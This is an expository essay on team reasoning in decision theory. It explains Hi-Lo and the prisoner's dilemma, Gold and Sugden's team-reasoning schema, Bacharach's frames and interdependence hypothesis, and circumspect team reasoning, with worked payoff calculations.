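# Team reasoning and cooperation among agents that share or inherit a plan

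## Two games and the question "What should we do?"

Team reasoning is a theory of how people choose when they act as members of a group. A person who reasons this way works out which combination of actions, one for each member, would be best for the group, and then does her part. The theory belongs to decision theory and the philosophy of action. Economists and philosophers developed it because the standard theory of rational choice has trouble with some simple cases of people acting together.

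In the standard theory, only individuals are agents, but they need not be selfish. The philosopher Natalie Gold and the economist Robert Sugden point out in *Theories of Team Agency* (2007) that a person's preferences may include concern for other people or a dislike of inequality. She still acts on her own preferences, by asking "What should I do?"

Game theory applies this picture to situations where the result depends on what several people choose. Each player has some available actions, or strategies. A profile is one strategy for each player, and a payoff matrix gives each player a number for every profile, which is higher the more she wants the result. The numbers already reflect everything she cares about, including any willingness to give up money to spare the other player a loss. Colman and Gold (2017), in their review *Team reasoning*, state the two assumptions that game theorists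 then add. First, every player does what is best by her own payoffs, given what she knows and believes. Second, the first assumption and the whole matrix are common knowledge: every player knows them, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know that she knows them, and so on without end.

### Hi-Lo

In the game of Hi-Lo, two players who cannot communicate each choose "high" or "low". If both choose high, each gets 2. If both choose low, each gets 1. If they fail to match, neither gets anything. (In each cell Player 1's payoff comes first.)

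| | Player 2: high | Player 2: low |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: high | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Colman and Gold repeat a story that fits these numbers. Two neighbours enter a burning building from different sides. Two children are in one room and a third is in another some distance away. Each neighbour has time to reach only one room, and a rescue succeeds only if both go to the same one.

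A player's best reply is the strategy that gives her the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Here the best reply to high is high (2 rather than 0) and the best reply to low is low (1 rather than 0). A profile in which every strategy is a best reply to the others is a Nash equilibrium, so Hi-Lo has two, (high, high) and (low, low). One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody. In Hi-Lo, (high, high) Pareto-dominates (low, low).

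Almost nobody finds this game hard. Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden gave 56 students two versions of it, with money prizes in the ratio 10 to 1 in one and 10 to 9 in the other. In each version, 54 of the 56 chose high, according to Gold and Sugden's *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2006).

Surprisingly, no valid argument from the standard assumptions leads to that choice. If Player 1 thinks Player 2 will choose high with probability p, high is worth 2p to her and low is worth 1 − p, so she should choose high if p is greater than one third. But all she knows about Player 2 is that he is rational and faces the same matrix. He will choose high if he thinks the probability that she will is greater than one third, which depends on what he thinks she thinks about him, and so on without end. She could argue equally well for low, with a threshold of two thirds. Expecting both players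 to choose high is self-confirming, but so is expecting both to choose low. The players also can't conclude that they should choose high because both prefer it. As Gold and Sugden put it, that "because" has "no standing in the formal theory".

Many people find this hard to believe, but Colman and Gold show that one attempt to avoid it undermines itself. The argument is that Player 1, knowing nothing about Player 2's choice, should treat his two options as equally likely. High then has an expected payoff of 1 and low has one of one half, so she chooses high. But if this argument were valid, Player 2 could follow it too, foresee her choice, and choose high for certain, which contradicts the assumption that his chance of choosing high is one half. People may still reason in this rough way, and Gold and Sugden concede that most theories of imperfect rationality predict high. But it would be odd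 if people needed flawed reasoning to solve such a simple problem.

Another attempt appeals to salience, or how much an option stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1960 that people are very good at coordinating on whatever stands out, and (high, high) certainly stands out. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert answered in 1989 that salience gives a player no reason to choose an option unless she already has a reason to expect the other player to choose it, which brings back the regress. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in their 1988 general theory of how to select among equilibria, added an axiom that rational players choose a Pareto-dominant equilibrium when one exists. They admitted that the axiom was a stopgap, and Harsanyi dropped it a few years later.

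### The prisoner's dilemma

In Hi-Lo best-reply reasoning gives no answer. In the prisoner's dilemma it gives a definite answer that both players have cause to regret.

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1: defect | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Gold and Sugden suggest thinking of two people who fish the same waters over two seasons. A player cooperates by taking a moderate catch in the first season, which leaves enough fish to breed, and defects by taking a large one. Defecting brings a payoff of 5 instead of 4 if the other person cooperates, and 3 instead of 0 if the other person defects. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The only Nash equilibrium is (defect, defect), and (cooperate, cooperate) Pareto-dominates it.

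Theorists usually also require that mutual cooperation give each player more than she would get on average if the two took turns exploiting each other, or tossed a coin to decide who exploits whom. The matrix meets this condition, because mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and the alternatives average 2.5.

A game theorist can accept that individually rational choices sometimes produce a result everyone dislikes, which is unfortunate but not paradoxical. Gold and Sugden find the Prisoner's Dilemma puzzling because so many people cooperate, typically between 40 and 50 per cent when they play it once, anonymously and for money. Opinion about what a rational player ought to do splits in much the same way. One side correctly observes that defecting gives the best result *for me*, while the other observes, also correctly, that mutual defection is not the best result *for us*.

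### Reasoning as a member of a team

Gold and Sugden trace both puzzles to the question each player asks in standard theory, "What should I do?" That question has no determinate answer in Hi-Lo, and in the prisoner's dilemma the answer is "defect". If the players could ask "What should we do?" instead, the answer in Hi-Lo would obviously be (high, high), and (cooperate, cooperate) would at least be a credible answer in the prisoner's dilemma.

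To show that this is reasoning, and more than a warm feeling about one's partner, they write it out as a schema, a list of premises with a conclusion that follows from them. Let S be a set of people. Let U be a team payoff function, which gives each outcome a number according to how good it is for the group. A person identifies with S if she thinks of S as a unit of agency, a single agent pursuing a single objective. Then, from the point of view of one member:

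1. I belong to S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that everyone in S identifies with S.
3. It is common knowledge in S that everyone in S wants U to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in S that profile A gives a higher U than any other profile.

Therefore, I should choose my part of A.

In Hi-Lo, the two players' payoffs are always equal, so it is natural to let U equal them: 2 for (high, high), 1 for (low, low) and 0 for a mismatch. The profile (high, high) is the unique maximum, so each player concludes that she should choose high. The regress never starts because a team reasoner compares the four profiles and picks the best, rather than comparing her own two strategies based on a guess about what the other player will do.

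In the prisoner's dilemma, the players need to combine two payoffs, which may be unequal, into one number. How to define the group's good is disputed, but any measure works here if it treats the players alike and ranks mutual cooperation above both mutual defection and one-sided exploitation. The simplest is the average, which is 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 2.5 when one player exploits the other. Mutual cooperation has the highest average, so each player concludes that she should cooperate.

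The schema's premises limit where it applies. If two profiles tie for best, as when two people meet in a corridor and could pass equally well on the left or the right, premise 4 is false and no conclusion follows. Premise 2 is very hard to satisfy because people are often unsure who identifies with the group. Later versions of the theory relax it.

When S contains only one person, the schema becomes ordinary individual reasoning: I am the only member, I regard myself as an agent, this action serves my aims best, so I should do it. Gold and Sugden argue that someone who accepts this one-person version can object to the many-person version only by claiming that group agency is incoherent. They reply that the schema doesn't require a group mind, because individuals do all the reasoning and "we" is a term in their premises.

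Valid arguments can lead the same player to both "I should defect" and "I should cooperate" because, Gold and Sugden argue, the two arguments rest on incompatible premises. The first presupposes that I am the unit of agency, and the second that we are. A person may feel pulled both ways, and instrumental reasoning (reasoning about the best means to given aims) cannot settle which premise she should adopt, just as it cannot settle what her aims should be. Their account therefore shows that cooperating need not be a mistake, but it does not prove that defecting is one.

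Team reasoning also needs a step from "we should do A" to "I should do my part of A". The economist Michael Bacharach thought this step was a matter of logic, because someone who believes that two people meeting in a corridor should both keep left is already committed to keeping left herself. Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, notes that not everyone accepts the logical principle behind this, but she replies that standard decision theory has the same gap. A person acts at particular moments, and what suits her at one moment may not suit her over a lifetime, so a defender of the standard theory also has to explain why she should, at that moment, do her part in what is best for her whole life.

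### Changing the payoffs or changing the agent

The game theorist Ken Binmore has described the argument for rational cooperation in the dilemma as "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He insists that payoffs represent what the players are really trying to achieve. If Player 1 prefers 5 to 4 and 3 to 0, then by definition she will defect. If she cooperates, the matrix does not represent her preferences correctly, and the theorist should find one that does.

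Several economists have done this by adjusting the money payoffs. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt assume that people dislike being either better or worse off than others. Matthew Rabin assumes that people like to repay kindness with kindness and harm with harm. On this approach, a cooperator is an individual with more sociable preferences than the money payoffs suggest, so there is no need to talk about teams.

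Gold and Sugden accept Binmore's reading of payoffs, but with the condition that the numbers in the matrix measure a player's success *so long as she regards herself as a separate agent*. If she regards the two players together as the agent, her choice depends on different numbers. So team reasoning changes the payoffs too, as part of a change in who is acting.

One might wonder whether the change of agent adds anything. Suppose both players become perfectly impartial altruists, each wanting only to make the average payoff as high as possible, while each goes on choosing as an individual. Gold, in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, works this out for the matrix above:

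| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 4, 4 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Player 1: defect | 2.5, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

Defecting no longer dominates. If the other player cooperates, cooperating now brings 4 and defecting brings 2.5. If the other player defects, defecting still brings 3 and cooperating brings only 2.5. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both Nash equilibria, and both players do better under the first, so the altruists are playing a Hi-Lo game. Two people who have only goodwill towards each other can both defect because each expects the other to, and neither makes an error by the standards of best-reply reasoning.

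With these numbers, an altruist does better by cooperating whenever she thinks the other player's chance of cooperating is above one quarter. In practice, altruism and ordinary optimism may account for a good deal of cooperation. But in a single game between players who know only the matrix and each other's rationality, nothing supports even the modest belief that this chance is above one quarter. A team reasoner looking at the same numbers sees that 4 is the highest and does her part. Bacharach proved a general version of this point, which Gold reports. A plan that is best for the team is always an equilibrium among individuals who have each adopted the team's aim, but some equilibria among such individuals are not best for the team.

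The contrast is sharper in Hi-Lo, because the players' interests coincide from the start. Fehr and Schmidt's adjustment leaves the game unchanged, since the players are equally well off in every cell. Under Rabin's adjustment, (low, low) also remains an equilibrium. When both players choose low, each benefits the other as much as she can given the other's choice, so each is returning the other's kindness.

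Changing the payoffs can give an individual reasoner a reason to choose high. Suppose each player gets 1 if both choose high and 0 otherwise. High is then never worse than low and sometimes better. But neighbours with those payoffs would not care whether they saved one child or none, and they would no longer be playing Hi-Lo. The same method could also "explain" any behaviour, because one could always claim that the players wanted only the combination of choices they happened to make.

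### Where the theory came from

The earliest versions came out of moral philosophy. Colman and Gold credit Schelling with introducing the game in 1960, and Bacharach named it Hi-Lo in the 1990s. According to Gold and Sugden, David Hodgson was the first to build an argument on it, in 1967. He was writing about utilitarianism, the view that the right thing to do is whatever produces the most good. Act utilitarians apply that test to each action separately, while rule utilitarians apply it to rules for everyone to follow. Hi-Lo suggests that the two approaches can lead to different choices, contrary to what some philosophers had held. If two act utilitarians both choose low, each has done the best they could given what the other did, but the best rule for the pair would have had them both choose high.

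Donald Regan took this further in 1980 with cooperative utilitarianism. It holds that each person should work with whoever else is cooperating to bring about the best consequences they can, given how those who aren't cooperating behave. Susan Hurley proposed in 1989 that people should survey the units of agency open to them, ask which ought to exist, and help bring the best one about. In the same year, Gilbert wrote about "plural subjects", groups that people form by openly expressing a commitment to one another.

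Sugden and Bacharach brought these ideas into economics. Sugden's *Thinking as a Team* (1993) starts from the fact that many thousands of people, acting independently, give money to charities and public goods, which is hard to reconcile with self-interest. Bacharach proposed a broader revision of game theory in *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), which Gold and Sugden edited after his death. Regan and Hurley had treated the unit of agency as a choice that reason or morality could demand. Bacharach held that people do not choose it, and that psychology determines whether a player sees a problem as "ours" or "mine".

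## How a person comes to identify with a group

A team reasoner starts from the premise that she and the others identify with the group. To explain how a person comes to identify with a group, Bacharach used the idea of a frame, the set of concepts that a person uses when she thinks about a decision.

### Frames

Frames can change choices even when the options stay the same. Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Given this description, 72 per cent of people chose the certain programme. When the experimenters instead described that programme as one in which 400 people would certainly not be saved, 78 per cent chose the gamble. Standard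 decision theory cannot account for this, because it treats two descriptions of one option as the same option.

A frame also limits which options a person has in mind. In an example of Gold's, a shopper facing a crate of apples and a crate of oranges thinks she is choosing between an apple and an orange. It doesn't occur to her that she could choose between the apple at the top left and the one next to it.

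Bacharach built these observations into variable frame theory, which he first published in 1993. In this theory, a player can deliberately choose an object only under a description that her frame contains, and each frame comes to mind with some probability. Suppose two people win a prize if they separately pick the same ball out of five, one red and four blue. Players who don't notice colour can only pick at random, so they match one time in five. Players who notice colour face a game of Hi-Lo, because they can match for certain by both picking the red ball, or one time in four by both picking a blue one at random.

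According to Smerilli's (2010) *We-thinking and vacillation between frames*, Sugden's work on team reasoning gave Bacharach the explanation for why people choose high in Hi-Lo, and he then set out to develop his own version. He applied frames to the players themselves. A player can ask what we should do only if their frame includes the concept "we." According to *Beyond Individual Choice*, once the "we" frame comes to mind, the player identifies with the group and reasons as a member of it.

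This stretches the original theory. Somebody who notices that a ball is red need not care about its colour. But Bacharach's team reasoner knows about the "I" frame, because she realises that other players may be using it, yet she recognises only "we" reasons. Gold and Sugden, the book's editors, remarked that identification therefore seems to involve a commitment as well as an awareness of new concepts.

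Bacharach also thought that nobody can occupy the "I" and "we" frames at once. Some frames combine easily, so that a person can see a mark as both blue and a triangle. But if she can see some marks either as letters or as geometric shapes, she can't see them as both at the same moment, and Bacharach thought "I" and "we" were like this. The first page of his manuscript showed Rubin's vase, the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. In an unpublished 1997 paper he had allowed for a third frame, in which a player compares the two perspectives and cooperates if doing so is best for the group and no worse for herself, but he left it out of his later work.

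### What brings "we" to mind

Bacharach's main proposal was that a game can prompt the "we" frame when it has a structure he called strong interdependence. Smerilli sets out its three conditions. Both players prefer one outcome to another (common interest). They can bring about the better outcome only by acting together (copower). The worse outcome is a Nash equilibrium, so players who reason individually may end up there (standard solution).

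According to Bacharach's interdependence hypothesis, people become more likely to identify with a group when they perceive that its members all prefer one outcome to another, that no member can secure the better outcome alone, and that individual reasoning may lead to the worse one. The prisoner's dilemma of the previous section meets these conditions. Both players prefer the 4 each gets from mutual cooperation to the 3 each gets from mutual defection, but neither can secure mutual cooperation alone, and individual reasoning leads to mutual defection. Hi-Lo also meets the conditions, with (high, high) as the better outcome and (low, low) as the worse one.

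A player in the prisoner's dilemma might also realize that the other player could double-cross her, defecting because he expects her to cooperate. Bacharach suggested that this thought can inhibit group identification. Hi-Lo gives no reason for this worry because nobody gains by letting the other player down, so his theory implies that people should identify more readily in that game.

Bacharach distinguished the salience of such features from their effectiveness. A feature is salient if players tend to notice it, and effective if noticing it tends to encourage or inhibit identification. A player might see at once that she and a bitter rival would both gain by cooperating, yet feel no more inclined to identify with the rival. She might also be slow to notice the possibility of a double-cross, but much less inclined to identify with the other player once she does. Bacharach speculated that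 salience and effectiveness usually go together.

He had earlier considered a simpler idea, that people identify more when their interests are in greater harmony. Jonathan Tan and Daniel Zizzo measured this harmony by the correlation between the two players' payoffs across a game's outcomes. Smerilli gives an example of what this measure misses. In one prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. If the last two numbers are swapped, so that the lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator 4, the four pairs of payoffs are the same and the correlation is still −0.8. But each player now does best by cooperating whatever the other does, so there is no longer a dilemma. Unlike the correlation, strong interdependence depends on who can bring about which outcome.

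### From noticing to acting

Sugden also thinks that a person has to frame a problem as one for "us" before she can reason as a team member, but he differs from Bacharach over what happens next. To explain the difference, Gold divides the path from a frame to an action into three steps. Her example is the many shoppers who refused to buy South African oranges in the 1980s. Such a shopper had to notice where the oranges came from, treat their origin as relevant to her choice, and then act on it. She could fail at the last step through a mistake or weakness of will, or because she decided that the oranges' origin was not a reason she wanted to endorse.

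A team reasoner notices that the players could act together, comes to see the group's goal as a reason for her own choice, and acts on that reason. Gold places identification at the second step.

Bacharach thought that psychological processes lead a person to identify with a group and then to reason as a member of it. He used the word "affiliation" for the process by which someone who is thinking about a group comes to think of it as "us". In his account, team reasoning then follows automatically, although he conceded in a footnote that this was a simplification and that a person might identify with a group without reasoning as a member of it.

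Sugden holds that a person makes decisions at both the second and the third step. She may see the problem as one for the team and still have to decide whether to endorse team reasoning. He compares endorsing it to committing oneself to a way of reasoning. Endorsement is also separate from assurance, the confidence that the others will do their parts. She might be certain that everyone else will cooperate and still decline to reason as a team member.

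Sugden can easily describe someone who sees that she and a colleague could both gain by cooperating, agrees that this counts for something, and still decides to look after herself. Under Bacharach's main theory, either she was never really in the "we" frame or she has returned to the "I" frame. However, many people who cooperate report nothing like a decision about how to reason. The right choice just looks obvious to them, and Bacharach's account fits them better.

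Bacharach also argued against letting people choose their frames. The philosopher David Gauthier had proposed in 1975 that players should choose whichever description of a game would lead to the best result if everybody adopted it. Bacharach objected that a person can't change her description of the world because another would be more convenient, any more than she can change her beliefs for that reason. This is a good objection to choosing what to notice, but it has less force against Sugden's third step, where the person already has the description and is deciding what to do about it. Neither Bacharach nor Sugden thinks that instrumental reasoning can settle the matter.

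### Moving back and forth between frames

Bacharach admitted that his theory took as given the probability that a player identifies with the group, when this ought to depend on the game. The double-cross posed a further problem. To fear one, a player must imagine herself cooperating as a member of the team and the other player reasoning as an individual who expects her to cooperate. She has to move between frames, but the interdependence hypothesis describes movement only from "I" to "we".

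In Smerilli's model, a player can switch between the "I" and "we" frames in either direction. She checks a conclusion reached in one frame from the other, and tends to switch if it looks unsatisfactory from there. In Hi-Lo, individual reasoning may lead to (low, low), which the players as a pair would want to leave, while team reasoning leads to (high, high), which neither individual wants to leave. Players therefore switch only from "I" to "we", and then stay in the "we" frame.

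Individual reasoning can sometimes help a team reasoner. Smerilli describes a game in which two profiles tie for best for the team, so team reasoning can't choose between them. Each player would gain by deserting the first profile, but neither would gain by deserting the second, so a team reasoner can break the tie by checking both from the "I" frame.

In the prisoner's dilemma neither frame is stable. Mutual defection is unsatisfactory for us and mutual cooperation is unsatisfactory for me, so the player keeps switching. Smerilli measures the pull in each direction by what a change would gain. Let p be the chance of switching from "we" to "I" at any moment, and let it be proportional to what the individuals could gain by deserting the team's best profile. Let q be the chance of switching from "I" to "we", proportional to what the team could gain by leaving the individual equilibrium. In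 the long run,

probability of reasoning as an individual = p / (p + q).

With the payoffs in the previous section, each player could gain 1 by defecting when both are cooperating (5 rather than 4). The team, measured by the average payoff, could gain 1 by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation (4 rather than 3). If p depends on the average of the two players' temptations, the individual and team incentives are equal, and each frame has a probability of one half. Smerilli reports this figure for the dilemma and notes that about half of the people in experiments cooperate.

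The match is less impressive than it looks because it depends on averaging the two temptations. In a worked example of a larger game, Smerilli adds them instead, which here would lower the probability of team reasoning to one third. Her theory requires only that p rise as either temptation rises, so its predictions about changes are firmer than those about levels. For instance, if the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rose from 5 to 6, the probability of team reasoning would fall from one half to one third with averaging, and from one third to one fifth with adding.

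The model also has no inputs except the payoffs, so two members of the same club would be as likely to identify with each other as two members of rival clubs, if both pairs faced the same payoffs.

### Social categories

In *Team reasoning and group identification*, Hindriks (2012) draws on research into social identity, the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to groups. He accepts that people who identify with a group change both their aims and their idea of who is acting. But he argues that they come to identify with it when a social category, such as a nationality or a profession, becomes salient, and not, as Bacharach thought, when they perceive a conflict between individual and collective interests. Hindriks would also revise Sugden's theory. In his view, people trust one another to act as team members because it is common knowledge that they belong to the same group,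 and they don't need evidence of how the others have behaved.

The psychologist Hirotaka Imada notes that people cooperate more with members of their own group than with outsiders across many settings. This doesn't show that identification is the cause, because people may also expect more cooperation from their own group or worry more about their reputation within it. De Dreu and colleagues (2023) argue that identification is more likely a consequence of cooperation than a cause. On their account, people who depend on one another begin to help one another, the help becomes reciprocal, and a sense of belonging follows. That may well be how many lasting groups form, but it can't explain why strangers cooperate in a single anonymous game, where no earlier cooperation could have created a sense of belonging.

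Hindriks's criticism refutes the claim that interdependence is the only trigger of group identification, or a necessary one. But Bacharach could give up that claim and keep most of his theory. His definition of affiliation already refers to a group with "some shared property", and in a 1995 paper he described people who cooperate when they are sure enough that the others belong to the same type as themselves. He added that the type might be the set of people playing the game. If so, interdependence could work by making that category salient, and the two explanations would be compatible but harder to tell apart. To separate them, a researcher would have to vary the categories while holding the payoffs fixed, and then do the reverse.

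### Conditional games

Hofmeyr and Ross (2019), in *Team agency and conditional games*, accept that people often act as members of teams, but doubt that they usually come to do so by reasoning. Children as young as 14 months will help an adult who seems to be struggling with a task, without any reward, and nobody supposes that they have worked out the best profile of actions. Hofmeyr and Ross therefore want a theory of team agency that covers habit, imitation and emotion as well as deliberation.

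Defenders of team reasoning can answer part of this. Gold points out that by "reasoning" decision theorists usually mean a reconstruction of the logic behind a person's behaviour, and they make no claim about what she actually thinks. Bacharach didn't expect people to be able to say which principles they reason by. But a reconstruction of how people act once they identify with a group doesn't explain what leads them to identify with it.

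Hofmeyr and Ross draw on Wynn Stirling's conditional games, in which one person's preferences can depend on another's. They imagine the chair of a company's board asking its members to consider a risky takeover. If she sends them the analysis before the meeting, they will probably arrive with settled views. If she presents it at the meeting, they can watch one another and adjust their preferences.

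For the prisoner's dilemma, Hofmeyr and Ross give each player an index of willingness to cooperate, α, and an index of willingness to exploit, β. Player 1's preferences are fixed, and Player 2's depend on hers. She gives a weight of α to mutual cooperation, β to exploiting Player 2, and the remaining 1 − α − β to mutual defection. If she favours mutual cooperation or mutual defection, he puts all his weight on the same outcome. If she favours exploiting him, he divides his weight according to his own indices. Stirling's method then combines the two sets of weights using the rules for combining probabilities.

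In their example Player 1 is inclined to cooperate (α = 0.6, β = 0.3) and Player 2 to exploit (α = 0.3, β = 0.6). Their formulas give the following game once Player 2 has taken Player 1's preferences into account:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 0.60, 0.69 | 0, 0.18 |
| Player 1: defect | 0.30, 0 | 0.10, 0.13 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, even though Player 2 started out as an exploiter. This is an effect of social influence, as Hofmeyr and Ross say, but much of it comes from the set-up. Under their formulas, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium whenever Player 1's α is greater than her β, whatever Player 2's indices are.

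Mutual defection is an equilibrium too, as Hofmeyr and Ross acknowledge, so the players face the same difficulty as the two altruists of the previous section, who could both defect because each expected the other to. Stirling has a further test, which selects a profile that maximises both a measure of the group's welfare and a measure of each individual's. Mutual cooperation passes it here. But a player who cooperates *because* a profile passes that test is choosing a profile and doing her part in it, rather than just giving her best reply to what she expects of the other player. This looks a good deal like team reasoning. Conditional games show how one person's attitudes can spread to another, but they leave open where the first person's attitudes came from, much as Bacharach left open the probability of identifying with a group.

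### Is the explanation circular?

A critic might suspect that these explanations assume what they should explain. A person is said to identify with a group because she sees the situation as a problem for "us", but seeing it that way seems to be the same thing as identifying with the group. The interdependence hypothesis can also sound circular. Hofmeyr and Ross describe strong interdependence as a contrast between what individual reasoning produces and what is optimal for the group. If a player has to know what is best for the group before she can identify with it, she already appears to be taking the group's point of view.

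The best reply is that Smerilli defines strong interdependence only in terms of individuals' payoffs. A player who is still asking "What should I do?" can see that she would prefer 4 to 3, that the other player would too, that neither can get 4 alone, and that individual reasoning will leave them both with 3. She doesn't need a team payoff function to see this, or the thought that the two of them are one agent. Gold's distinction between regarding a group as an agent and regarding oneself as part of it helps here, because a spectator could see that two strangers would make a good team without feeling that she belonged to it.

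That perception then causes the person to think in terms of "we". An argument is circular if its conclusion appears among its premises, but affiliation is something that happens to a person, and the interdependence hypothesis is a claim about when it happens, which could turn out to be false. This reply identifies a cause of affiliation without justifying it. It also leaves affiliation rather mysterious, because Bacharach named the process and suggested what triggers it but said little about how it works.

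The philosopher Jane Heal would reject the demand behind the objection. In *On Discussing What We Should Do*, she argues that people are often joint subjects of thought, and that philosophers should take the question "What should we do?" at face value instead of trying to analyse it into the thoughts of separate individuals. If she is right, a theory of team reasoning can use the concept "we" without first building it out of "I", which removes the worry about the concept. Her argument doesn't help predict which people will apply the concept to which partners, so it can supplement the interdependence hypothesis but not replace it.

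Sugden's account has a different circularity. In his view, a person can't think of herself as belonging to a team unless she is fairly confident that the others think of themselves that way. If everyone needs this confidence first, it is hard to see how anyone begins to identify with the team. Sugden looks for its source in public acts of commitment and in experience of how people in a population behave. Bacharach's players can begin without that confidence because they need only a sense of how likely the others are to identify.

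## Circumspect team reasoning: allowing for members who do not identify

The schema for team reasoning requires common knowledge that every member identifies with the group. Strangers who meet once in an experiment lack this knowledge. In Bacharach's theory, the "we" frame comes to mind for only some people, so a person who identifies with a group has to work out what is best for it when some of its members may not be thinking about the group at all.

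### When everyone knows who is missing

In the simpler case, those who identify know exactly who doesn't. Bacharach called reasoning in this case restricted team reasoning. In Gold and Sugden's description, S is the whole group, and T, the team, contains the members of S who identify with S. The members of T take the behaviour of everyone else as fixed and look for the combination of their own actions that maximises the team payoff function U. Each then does her part. Regan's cooperative utilitarianism has this form, with S as all people, T as the cooperative utilitarians and U as the overall good.

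U measures how well things go for everyone in S, including the people outside T. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, Player 1 identifies with the pair but knows that Player 2 does not and will defect. Player 1 is then the only member of the team. If she cooperates, Player 2 exploits her, and if she defects, both defect. In the fishing game, if the team payoff is the average of the two players' payoffs, it is 2.5 when she cooperates and 3 when she defects, so she should defect.

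Pacuit and Roy use a dilemma with different numbers, in which two colleagues can each work hard or do the minimum. Each gets 3 if both work hard and 1 if neither does. If only one works hard, that one gets 0 and the other gets 4. The average is now 2 when only one works hard and 1 when neither does, so under restricted team reasoning Player 1 should work hard even when she knows her partner will do the minimum. Working hard lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 3, and U does not depend on which of them gains.

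In Bacharach's theory, she can't identify only with T, the people who are on her side, and leave the free rider's gains out of the sum. Gold and Sugden explain that identification is each individual's response to the situation, and it has to happen before there is a team. If the team did the identifying, there would be an infinite regress.

Bacharach preferred a more general version. Gold (2014) explains in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* that people often don't know for certain whether the other members will identify, or what those who don't identify will do.

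### The expected value of a protocol

In circumspect team reasoning, each member identifies with the group with probability ω, independently of the others. A protocol assigns an action to every member of S, but only those who identify follow it. A team reasoner picks the protocol with the highest expected team payoff, allowing for the chance that some members do not identify, and does her part in it.

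The schema's knowledge requirement also has to change, because people who never think in terms of "we" can't share knowledge about "us". Gold and Sugden therefore require only that those who identify with the group know the relevant facts, know that any others who identify know them, and so on. They compare this to an underground organisation divided into cells. A new recruit swears an oath and learns that every member has sworn the same one, so she knows what all the members have promised without knowing who most of them are.

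If a player in the prisoner's dilemma does not identify with the team, that player reasons as an individual and defects. Let uC be the team payoff when both cooperate, uD when both defect, and uF when one cooperates and the other defects (F for "free riding"). Gold and Sugden give the expected payoff of each protocol. The last column simplifies the formulas by setting uC = 1 and uD = 0, and writes u for uF on that scale.

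| Protocol | Expected team payoff | With uC = 1, uD = 0, uF = u |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | uD | 0 |
| One cooperates, one defects | ωuF + (1 − ω)uD | ωu |
| Both cooperate | ω²uC + 2ω(1 − ω)uF + (1 − ω)²uD | ω² + 2ω(1 − ω)u |

In the bottom row, both players identify with probability ω², exactly one does with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither does with probability (1 − ω)². Changing the scale is harmless, because subtracting the same amount from every payoff and dividing by a positive number leaves the order of the protocols as it was. For any dilemma,

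u = (uF − uD) / (uC − uD).

Suppose u is negative, so that the group would rather see both players defect than see one exploit the other. The middle protocol is then worth less than 0, and the choice is between the other two. Cooperation is at least as good as defection when

ω² + 2ω(1 − ω)u ≥ 0.

Dividing by ω, which is positive, gives ω + 2(1 − ω)u ≥ 0. Collecting the terms in ω gives ω(1 − 2u) ≥ −2u, and so

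ω ≥ 2u / (2u − 1).

If u is zero or more, there is no threshold. The cooperative protocol is best at every positive ω, because a lone cooperator does not harm the group and there is always some chance that both players will cooperate.

Gold and Sugden give only the general formula, which is easy to apply to the fishing game. The team payoff is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if both defect and 2.5 if only one cooperates, so u = (2.5 − 3)/(4 − 3) = −0.5 and the threshold for ω is −1/−2, or one half. At ω = 0.8, the cooperative protocol has an expected team payoff of 0.64 × 4 + 0.32 × 2.5 + 0.04 × 3 = 3.48, against 3 for mutual defection. At ω = 0.4 the expected payoff is only 2.92, so the person who identifies should defect, and her behaviour then looks the same as that of someone who doesn't identify.

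When U is the average payoff, u is positive if, compared with mutual defection, the exploiter gains more than the victim loses, and negative if the exploiter gains less. In the fishing game, the exploiter gains 2 (5 instead of 3) and the victim loses 3 (0 instead of 3), so u is negative. In Pacuit and Roy's game, the exploiter gains 3 and the victim loses 1, so u is positive. A group that disliked inequality would rate exploitation lower and need more confidence before it cooperated. If the fishing pair valued one-sided exploitation at 1 instead of 2.5, u would be −2 and the threshold would rise from one half to four fifths.

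The dilemma is a convenient case because defection is dominant, so members who fail to identify will defect. It isn't clear what they will do in Hi-Lo, where best-reply reasoning gives no answer. If the payoffs are 2 for (high, high) and 1 for (low, low), and people who fail to identify choose by tossing a coin, the team's best protocol is for both to choose high, whatever the value of ω. But if they always choose low, (high, high) is worth 2ω² + (1 − ω)², which exceeds the 1 from (low, low) only when ω is above two thirds. A team reasoner therefore needs a view about what members who fail to identify will choose, as well as how likely members are to identify.

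### Before and after identifying

A player who calculates the value of the cooperative protocol has already identified, so it is puzzling that the formula includes the cases in which neither player identifies or only the other one does. She knows that neither case has arisen. Perhaps she should leave both out and ask how good each protocol is given that she will carry out her own part.

Gold and Sugden don't make this calculation, but it takes only a line. If Player 1 identifies, the cooperative protocol is worth ω + (1 − ω)u on the simplified scale, because Player 2 joins her with probability ω and exploits her otherwise. This is at least 0 when

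ω ≥ u / (u − 1).

In the fishing game the threshold is now one third instead of one half, so the two calculations give different answers when ω is between those values. At ω = 0.4, if Player 1 leaves out the cases in which she doesn't identify, cooperation is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3.1, which is better than the 3 from mutual defection. Cooperation is worse than mutual defection if she includes those cases, because it is then worth 2.92.

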